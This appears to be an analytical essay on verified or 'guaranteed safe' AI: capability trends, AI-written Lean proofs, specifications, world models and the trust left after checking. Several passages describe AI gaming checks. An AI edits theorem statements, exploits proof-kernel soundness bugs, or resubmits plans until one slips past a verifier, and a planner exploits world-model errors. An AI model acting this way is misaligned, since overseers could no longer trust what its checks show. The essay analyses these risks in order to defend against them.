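METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures the progress of frontier models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

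These figures are rough. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. The tasks are also mostly software work that a program can mark. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in the November tests, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

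Records of everyday work give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real workplaces. He seems right about the length of task AI can handle, since OpenAI's agents reached a success rate of about half at two to four hours, far short of 27 hours. But the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates had at least roughly doubled in seven months.

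Frontier models can also do a much wider range of tasks than the structured systems. In the same autumn, AI systems produced the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released and the proofs about Signal's encryption library. Neither NET-VISA nor the Minecraft assistant could attempt either job.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification programs, that developers have attached to language models. If he is right, this helps the case for structured components but not necessarily for the rebuilding route, because a frontier model can use a good structured component as a tool. An agent with access to NET-VISA, for instance, could look for nuclear tests as well as NET-VISA does and then write the report. Engineers who build AI entirely from understood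 parts would find it hard to stay ahead on performance, because their competitors could use the same parts. The engineers' remaining advantage would be that they could work out how their whole system behaves.

### Russell's 2023 list

In his Senate testimony, Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce general-purpose AI. He named three things that were still missing:

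1. a design that necessarily gives an AI a consistent internal model of the world;
2. a truly cumulative approach to learning and discovery;
3. a way for AI systems to plan and manage their activity over long periods.

If frontier models had stalled for lack of these, the rebuilding route would have had time to catch up. A year later, Russell still thought large language models might be a detour.

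Later results have made the third item largely out of date. Russell argued in 2023 that a language model couldn't deliberate for long, because it processed its input through a fixed number of layers before producing any output. Reasoning models get round this by writing out intermediate steps and using them as input for the next ones. The horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 27 hours for the latest models come from different sets of tasks, but no plausible correction would remove the difference. Russell had warned the senators against complacency because many groups were already working on the weaknesses he described. Projects that last months or years are still well beyond the measured horizons.

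The second item is partly out of date. Later proofs can build on a theorem that a computer has checked, so mathematics written by AI can accumulate. AI also helps to develop its own successors. METR spent several months investigating this at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Russell's LIGO example requires more than proving theorems, because somebody has to design an instrument and find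 out whether it works.

The first item still stands because of the word "necessarily". As evidence that ChatGPT had no consistent model of the world, Russell cited a conversation in which it said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other. A newer model may never make that mistake, but that doesn't show that its design rules out such mistakes. A probabilistic program's design can rule them out. If the tunnel program calculates exactly and puts the probability of an earthquake at 0.77, it must put the probability of no earthquake at 0.23, because it calculates both from the same list of possible days. The program may be wrong about earthquakes, but its answers can't contradict each other.

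Most developments since 2023 weaken the claim that frontier models lack some ability that only structured systems can supply, but they leave the argument about guarantees largely unchanged.

### Arriving three years late

Suppose a team on the rebuilding route needs three years to match today's best public models. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double ten times in those three years, growing by a factor of about 1,000. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. Even if the team's system then doubled its horizon every 1.8 months, twice as fast as its competitors', closing the gap would take another three years.

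This calculation extrapolates a trend, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Horizons double every | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 7 months | 3-fold | 35-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 8-fold |

The top row shows the result if AI's help with research halved the present doubling time. A million-fold increase would take the horizon to about 14,000 years of one person's work, which is probably not a meaningful figure. The slower rates are easier to imagine, but even an eightfold gap would matter a great deal to a company selling a general assistant.

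The three years are also an assumption. NET-VISA took much longer than that to reach routine use, and it does only one job. But using frontier models may be the best way for the rebuilding route to keep up, since they could write much of the code for a structured system, as in several of the proposals between the two routes. If their help cut the work to one year, the gap at the present rate would be a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

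For a fixed job, the gap may not matter. Suppose the grid battery could earn £1,000 a day with perfect knowledge of tomorrow's electricity prices, and a controller made of understood parts earns £920. A competitor could add at most £80 a day, whether its horizon is 27 hours or 14 years. The owner might well give up that £80 for a controller that engineers can trace and correct.

Trading is only partly a fixed job. If the owners of other batteries get better forecasts, they will buy more when power is cheap and sell more when it is expensive, which will narrow the price differences and shrink the £920. Keeping a voltage steady involves no such competition. The conventional controller in Damare and colleagues' microgrid was slower than the neural network, but if it is fast enough for the equipment today, it will still be fast enough when frontier models are far more capable.

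## Can frontier models produce the proofs, specifications and world models that checking needs?

The checking route needs a specification, a proof and, usually, a world model for every job. People used to make all three by hand, which took so long that few developers tried. AI is now very good at finding proofs but much less reliable at writing specifications. Most of the evidence that it can write world models comes from games and small data sets.

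### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found in about six weeks with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has consequences for the spacing of the prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its remaining zeros have a real part of ½.

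Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of writing the argument out for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel and others written by different programmers in different languages. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in several separately written kernels. Two of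 the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The organisations ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, rebuilt the whole project on an isolated machine and got the same 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. He also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors (Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)). Con-leche checked the proof in about three and a quarter minutes (Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)), while finding it had taken about 18,000 times as long.

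By the end of November, a team of mathematicians had cut the original proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length (Datta (2026), *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The shorter version matters mainly to people who want to know why the hypothesis is true. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he didn't yet understand the proof, though he considered the computer far pickier than himself (Associated Press (2026), *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). A battery owner doesn't need that kind of understanding and only needs to know that the schedule is safe.

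AI can also turn existing mathematics into a form that computers can check. After several unsuccessful attempts, Anthropic's agents converted Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard concluded that other people can now build on such conversions (TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*). The startup Axiom Math has since converted the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines.

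The hardest proofs can still be expensive. ENTER.CO cites a reported $15 million and 10,000 AI systems for OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Everyday checking needs much easier proofs. For one day's battery schedule, the proof consists of 24 additions and some comparisons.

### Proofs about working software

Before AI could help, the standard example of how much work verified software takes was seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, one expert verifies about 435 lines of code a year.

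In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use for tasks such as opening images or compressed files. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the motive is that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so developers need a way to prove that the bugs aren't there.

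The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs and watch for crashes. Google already runs such tests on these libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the researchers turned the expected outcomes of 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, with no crash, no failed assertion (a check the programmer put in the code) and no memory-safety error, such as writing to memory that belongs to something else. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

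The theorems cover only the 239 entry points, not everything else a library can do. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Most phones and laptops use other chips, and many programs run several threads at once. Claude also had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so those proofs apply to the patched code. It found no proof for some other targets.

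Comparing "a few weeks" with seL4's 20 person-years also makes the AI look somewhat better than it should. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs mostly show that the libraries don't crash. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could pass, unless one of the assertions tested for that. Google DeepMind's four weeks of work on Signal's encryption are a better comparison, because its agents proved that the library protects messages in specified ways. Even allowing for this difference, proving things about software now takes far less work than it used to.

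Part of the saving came from the choice of property. "Never crash" means nearly the same thing for every library, and the fuzz tests already contained the details, so nobody had to write down what an image library should do.

### Writing down what people want

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make proofs easy to produce and that the difficult part would become defining the specification. He wrote in a post that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). But the proof is only useful if the specification expresses what he wanted.

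Sorting a list of numbers shows how a draft specification can go wrong. Suppose an AI writes only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. For the input 3, 1, 3, this allows the right answer, 1, 3, 3, but it also allows the list 7, 8 or an empty list, so a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification. If the AI adds that the input and output must contain the same numbers, the specification still allows 1, 3, because it doesn't require the second 3. If the AI fixes this but writes "larger than" instead of "at least as large as", no output is acceptable for this input, so no program can meet the specification.

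People can find these faults without reading any logic, by trying a draft on answers they already know to be right or wrong. A draft that accepts 7, 8 is too weak, and one that rejects 1, 3, 3 is too strong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong for about half the tasks, and proofs for fewer than one in twenty. Models have since become far better at writing proofs. They may not improve as fast at writing specifications, because checking a specification requires examples that somebody has already judged.

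A more recent experiment measured how well models can work out rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that violates the implicit rules for how software should work. For example, a database should find the same records whichever index it uses. The researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on old versions of four projects containing 21 such bugs, which people had since found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, by arguing informally about whether the code was correct, the model found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. With ordinary code review, it found 11 when it had to infer the rule and 20 when told.

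This comparison makes the model look worse at inferring rules than it is. A large program has to obey hundreds of rules, so naming the one it breaks also shows the model where to look. Newer models did better without the hint, and Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs by code review. But recent models had also memorized many of the older bugs from their training data. Of the nine bugs that no model had memorized, Mythos 5.2 found five. That is respectable for finding bugs, but an engineer who wanted a complete specification would still be missing many rules and wouldn't know which ones.

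In mathematics, experts have usually agreed on the exact statement long before anyone proves it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, more than a year before Alpöge's proof. The statement is one sentence, but it depends on their definition of the zeta function, which took a whole project. If they had accidentally defined the function to equal 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros. The statement "every nontrivial zero has real part ½" would then be trivial to prove, and Lean would have accepted the proof even though it was worthless. Sutherland therefore also tested whether Alpöge's proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Engineers could do something similar by deriving a consequence that the customer can recognise, such as "at 8 p.m. tomorrow the battery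 will hold at least 10 megawatt-hours".

A specification may also be right about a design but wrong about the program people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't promise that the three agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out.

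AI agents are getting better at keeping large bodies of definitions consistent. Axiom's agents did this for the Stacks Project, where each definition builds on earlier ones, although the company's team doubted at first that they could (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). But mathematicians had spent two decades wording those definitions precisely. A hospital's procedures leave much more to the staff's common sense, so an AI that formalised them would have to ask or guess what the staff would do.

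### Describing the world

For a proof about software, the world model is a description of the computer. RISC-V is relatively easy to describe, but the x86 chips in most servers and many personal computers are harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program running on an x86 chip. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 combined frontier models with expert guidance. They model the machine code that the chip executes, so they don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. This kind of world model can be close to exact because people designed the chip and documented what each instruction should do.

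In games, too, somebody has already fixed the rules. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Tang, Key and Ellis had an agent explore small grid worlds, including one where it pushes boxes, while a language model wrote a Python program to predict the result of each action. When a prediction was wrong, the language model edited the program. A planner then used the program to choose actions. The agent needed much less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could reuse what it knew in a new environment by changing some of the code.

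Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) went further in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave a language model a game's rules in English and records of some play. The model wrote code to determine which moves are legal, what each move leads to and when the game ends, and a conventional search program used this code to choose moves. They tested ten games, half of which involved hidden information, and invented four of them so that they couldn't have been in the model's training data. In nine of the ten, this combination played at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, did when it chose moves directly. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' premise that it can be easier to write a world model than a good policy, though only for worlds whose rules are already written down.

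In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) had a language model propose probabilistic programs to explain real-world data sets, check how well they fitted and revise them. Some of the resulting models were as good as those designed by human experts. But a model can fit its data well and still fail in conditions the data don't include, and a safety guarantee often depends on those conditions.

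A drug pump in a hospital illustrates what a language model can't supply. The pump delivers *r* milligrams an hour, and each hour the body removes a fraction *k* of the amount *A* that it contains:

d*A*/d*t* = *r* − *kA*.

The amount rises until it levels off at *r*/*k*. Suppose doctors want it to settle between 40 and 100 milligrams, and *k* ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 among patients. For a patient who removes the drug slowly, the pump can deliver at most 10 milligrams an hour, since 10/0.1 = 100. For a patient who removes it quickly, the pump must deliver at least 12, since 12/0.3 = 40. No single rate can be proved right for every patient, so the verifier would reject every plan. If a blood test then shows that this patient's *k* is between 0.15 and 0.2, any rate from 8 to 15 milligrams an hour will work. A frontier model can write the equation in seconds, but someone still has to test the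 patient's blood to narrow the range of *k*.

An electricity grid is in some ways easier to model than a patient, because engineers know the equations for current and voltage and built the equipment themselves. The model still needs thousands of measurements, and it has to include customers, whose behaviour no known equation describes. Economies are even harder to model. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a relationship measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one. A world model of an economy would have to predict how people will react to the AI's plan using only data from before the plan existed, and none of the experiments with games or data sets comes close to that.

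Building such a model is open-ended research, which frontier models still do less well than their mathematical ability might suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A modeller with these habits might have stopped at the first tunnel program and never thought of storms. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them audit their own world models. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. For now, frontier models are useful for drafting a world model, but experts have to decide what belongs in it.

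### How much work can anyone specify?

Hatfield-Dodds complains that the case for feasibility rests on closed domains. Most of the best recent results fit this complaint because they are in mathematics, compiled code and board games, which are among the most closed domains.

In the domains where checking works, people also had a reason to write exact rules before AI came along. Chip designers, for example, have to specify a chip exactly in order to make it. In a less obvious case that Mehta mentions, French researchers used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The legislature had already written most of the specification, because a law has to state who gets how much.

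Many jobs are partly like this.

| Job | What people can specify | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Running a grid battery | Limits on charge, temperature and power | How much wear is worth the extra profit |
| Encrypting messages | Who is able to read a message | Whether the recipient is an impostor |
| Paying family benefits | The amount due, given the facts | Whether an applicant's account is true |
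| Running a drug pump | The highest and lowest amount in the body | Whether the patient should have the drug |
| Answering a complaint | Which records the reply must not disclose | Whether the reply is honest and fair |

People can probably specify only a small share of useful work completely, because most of what they do in offices, such as advising, negotiating and persuading, has no exact statement of success. They can set at least one useful limit on a much larger share. For example, a company can't specify a good negotiation, but it can prove that its AI negotiator never agrees to pay more than £500 without approval. The guarantee covers only that limit, so the negotiator may still insult a supplier or agree to other terms the company will regret.

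Advocates can answer Hatfield-Dodds by pointing out how much depends on the closed domains. Ammann's examples include electrical grids and supply chains, and advocates could add water treatment, railway signalling and payment systems. A grid operator employs few people compared with the offices it supplies, but those offices can't do much without electricity. Counting hours of work therefore understates the value of making infrastructure provably safe.

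Verified infrastructure would also give some protection against unverified AI. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes startups and laboratories that want to prove the world's software free of dangerous flaws because leading AI systems can now find and exploit them so quickly. If a library provably never writes outside its own memory, an attacker can't exploit that kind of memory error in it, however capable the attacker's AI is. So a guarantee in a closed domain can reduce the harm from AI in an open one, which Hatfield-Dodds's complaint leaves out.

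This protection covers only what the specification covers. Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Attackers can also target people instead of code. In AISI's hacking test, the agent with false identities pressured a software maintainer, and no theorem about memory would have prevented that.

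## How much trust in the AI remains after its work has been checked?

People who use a checked proof have to trust the checker, the axioms and the statement somebody chose to prove, but not the AI that wrote the proof. They have to trust more things when the work involves code, specifications and world models, and the AI may have produced some of those things itself.

### Proofs

A soundness bug lets a proof kernel accept a false statement. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper about a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, describes these bugs as rare. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers closed five ways of proving a contradiction, and AI had helped people find or exploit all five.

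The best known came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have believed the conjecture for nearly a century. Kumar's disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. According to the developers' own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix within an hour of his report.

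The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but according to the Lean (2026) release notes, Kumar had shown that one proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

This weakens the argument for using several checkers. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million. If the faults are accidental and the checkers' bugs are unrelated, both will accept about one faulty proof in a trillion. But an author who knows one bug in each checker can write a proof that passes both every time. Separately written checkers can also make the same mistake. In August nanoda accepted another bogus proof that had passed Lean's kernel, according to the Lean notes for that month. Lean's developers (2026) still encourage people to write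 more kernels, because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug.

Lean's kernel is also more complicated than the few hundred lines that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. It stores earlier answers to save time, and one of the August bugs made its answer to a question depend on which questions it had already processed. Another bug was in the software that the kernel relies on to manage its memory. The kernel also uses a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and old versions of that library sometimes give wrong results.

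Other mistakes lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that handles text. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about a Lean command that runs compiled code and accepts the answer, which means people have to trust the whole compiler as well. The paper recommends the strictest possible checking when developers reward models for accepted proofs during training. A model that earns the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving a theorem may learn to look for bugs.

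According to the Lean notes for September, the last three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source. On the checking route, every proof comes from an untrusted source. An AI that makes honest mistakes will hardly ever trigger a soundness bug, but one that tries everything to get a proof accepted might find one. So the author of a proof matters a little as long as the kernel has bugs.

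Programmers can reduce this risk by proving the checker itself correct, as they did with two of the checkers for the Riemann hypothesis. *Keel* (2026) describes another verified checker, for small programs that run inside the core of an operating system. Each program comes with a certificate, much as in Russell's proposal for proof-carrying code. The researchers altered certificates about 64 million times and fed them to Keel and to an older, unverified checker. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory. The tests exposed five bugs in the older checker, including two that no other method had found. A 180-byte certificate could make the older checker read from an invalid address. The researchers tested Keel despite having a proof because the proof assumes that the compiler and the computer's memory match their mathematical description.

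The axioms are a much smaller worry. A proof of safety shows that a statement follows from the axioms, and Kang and Kim point out that the statement might still be false if the axioms contradict each other. Nobody can completely rule out a contradiction, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. But mathematicians have used comparable axioms for about a century without finding one, and a battery owner can reasonably rely on that record.

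The statement being proved needs more care. *The Equational Theories Project* notes that some AI tools in code editors may change theorem statements and the definitions they depend on, as well as the proofs. An AI that can't prove a battery never drops below 10 megawatt-hours might succeed after changing the 10 to a 1. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement was identical to the one already in Mathlib (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). The battery's engineers can make the same comparison if they keep their own copy of the specification where the AI can't edit it.

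### Verified code

In April 2026 a programmer tested a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The programmer removed the proofs so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it attack the library for about 19 hours. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two bugs elsewhere.

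One bug was in the part that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but that sum starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file gave *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than they could hold.

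Other verified systems have failed in similar places. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified passes. Ammann mentions a US military research programme in which hired attackers tried persistently to break into systems with verified components, including a manned helicopter, and the components held up. This is good evidence that the proofs work where programmers apply them.

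Customers may not know which parts of a library have been verified. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. A week later CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, and the firm answered with a post titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026). Whoever is right, an attacker can use a hole in any part of a library. If an AI has written all of a library and proved half of it correct, the customer is still trusting the AI for the other half.

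The verified half also requires trust in the AI wherever the specification leaves it a choice. For example, the compression theorem doesn't limit how long compression takes, and a program that left every file at its original size would satisfy it. More generally, an output can pass its check and still contain something nobody wanted.

A proof about software includes a description of the hardware but can't show that the real hardware matches it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Andrew Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors. Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system and reveal later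 changes, but she accepts that people would also need hardware they can trust.

### Specifications

According to Ammann's thesis, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". No proof-checking kernel can establish that a specification expresses what people want, so people have to judge that themselves, using whatever examples and counterexamples they can get.

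Experienced users of proof assistants have long worried more about this than about soundness bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. He wrote this years before AI could search for soundness bugs, and the Collatz episode might make him revise his view of them, but his point about the other errors still seems right.

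A specification that has worked for years may fail once a capable AI starts planning around it. Suppose the battery's specification keeps the temperature at a sensor on the casing below 45 degrees. In ordinary use the cells inside are never more than 3 degrees hotter, so the rule protects them. But rapid bursts of charging heat the cells long before the casing warms up. An AI seeking the most profitable schedule may find that such bursts let it trade more, and the cells could reach 70 degrees while the sensor reads 44. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning.

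The computer scientist Tom Dietterich doubts that anyone can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require knowing exactly how uncertain we are about everything relevant, including things that have never happened before. Ammann replies that her approach doesn't require a complete account of safety. Engineers can specify the states a system must avoid without specifying the rest of human preferences. They can also publish the specification so that the people it affects can read it and object. This seems a good answer for the battery, since the owner needs only to replace the rule about the casing with one about the cells, but it helps less where nobody can list the states to avoid.

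### How reliable a world model has to be

Engineers can test a world model against measurements, but they can't prove that it is true. A thousand nights on which the battery leaked less than 0.5 megawatt-hours an hour don't rule out a larger leak on the coldest night of next winter. Engineers can, however, use the measurements to estimate how often the model is wrong.

Such an estimate limits the guarantee through Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest probability that the model is wrong in any one step and *n* is the number of steps. If ε is 0.0001 and *n* is 10,000, the guarantee is

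0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. A guarantee of 99% over the same number of steps needs an ε of about one in a million.

| Model wrong, per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

How long 10,000 steps take depends on how often the controller acts. If the battery's controller acts once an hour, they take nearly 14 months. In the microgrid that Damare and colleagues simulated, decisions came every 3.2 milliseconds, so 10,000 steps would take 32 seconds.

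The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. For example, if the battery leaks 0.8 megawatt-hours in an hour when it is half full, the leak causes no accident.

In another respect, the calculation can be too optimistic, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the chance of an error stays below ε whatever has happened so far. Suppose every period of 10,000 hours contains exactly one freezing hour in which the model fails, and nobody can predict when. Each hour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that hour, but every period contains an error. If engineers know only the average chance for each hour, they can conclude only that the probability of at least one error is no more than *n* × ε, which here is 100%. At one error in a million hours, the distinction hardly matters, because both calculations give about a 99% chance of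 no error in 10,000 hours.

Showing that ε is that small takes a lot of data. If engineers observe *N* independent steps without an error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*N*. To lower that bound to one in a million, they need 3 million hourly steps without an error, or 342 batteries running for a year. The conditions during those hours also have to resemble those in which the AI will later operate.

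### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

An AI that searches for good plans changes those conditions. Suppose the world model counts a million schedules as safe and is wrong about 100 of them. All 100 discharge the battery very quickly on cold nights, when the real leak is much larger than the model allows for. An engineer who tests schedules at random will see about one failure in 10,000 and may conclude that ε is 0.0001. But the 100 bad schedules sell more electricity than any of the others, and more than a correct model would allow. A planner that ranks schedules by profit therefore puts them at the top, and the model is wrong every time the owner runs the first schedule on the list.

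This can happen even if the planner intends no harm and has no information about the mistake. It only has to prefer profitable schedules, because the mistake makes some dangerous ones look both profitable and safe.

Repeated attempts add to the problem, because on the checking route an AI whose plan fails can submit another. Suppose it keeps submitting dangerous plans, and for one in 10,000 the danger doesn't show up in the world model. The chance that the verifier rejects 10,000 of them in a row is again about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one gets through. After 50,000 attempts the chance is over 99%, and a computer can check that many battery schedules in seconds. Counterexamples speed up the search, since they show an honest AI how to repair its plan and a dishonest one where the model is inaccurate. Operators could limit the number of attempts and investigate long runs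 of rejections, but they would lose some good plans that take many attempts to find.

People change their behavior in response to AI systems too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the old record is no longer much evidence that the car is safe. They argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

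One remedy is to keep the AI within the conditions that engineers have tested. For world models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues would use the specification to forbid the system to leave the range where the theory is accurate. The battery's engineers could forbid any discharge rate they haven't measured at the current temperature. The 100 bad schedules would then fail the check, even though the world model still contains the mistake. Ammann proposes another remedy, which is to replace the estimate of how often the model is wrong with a limit that the real system never exceeds.

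### Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections

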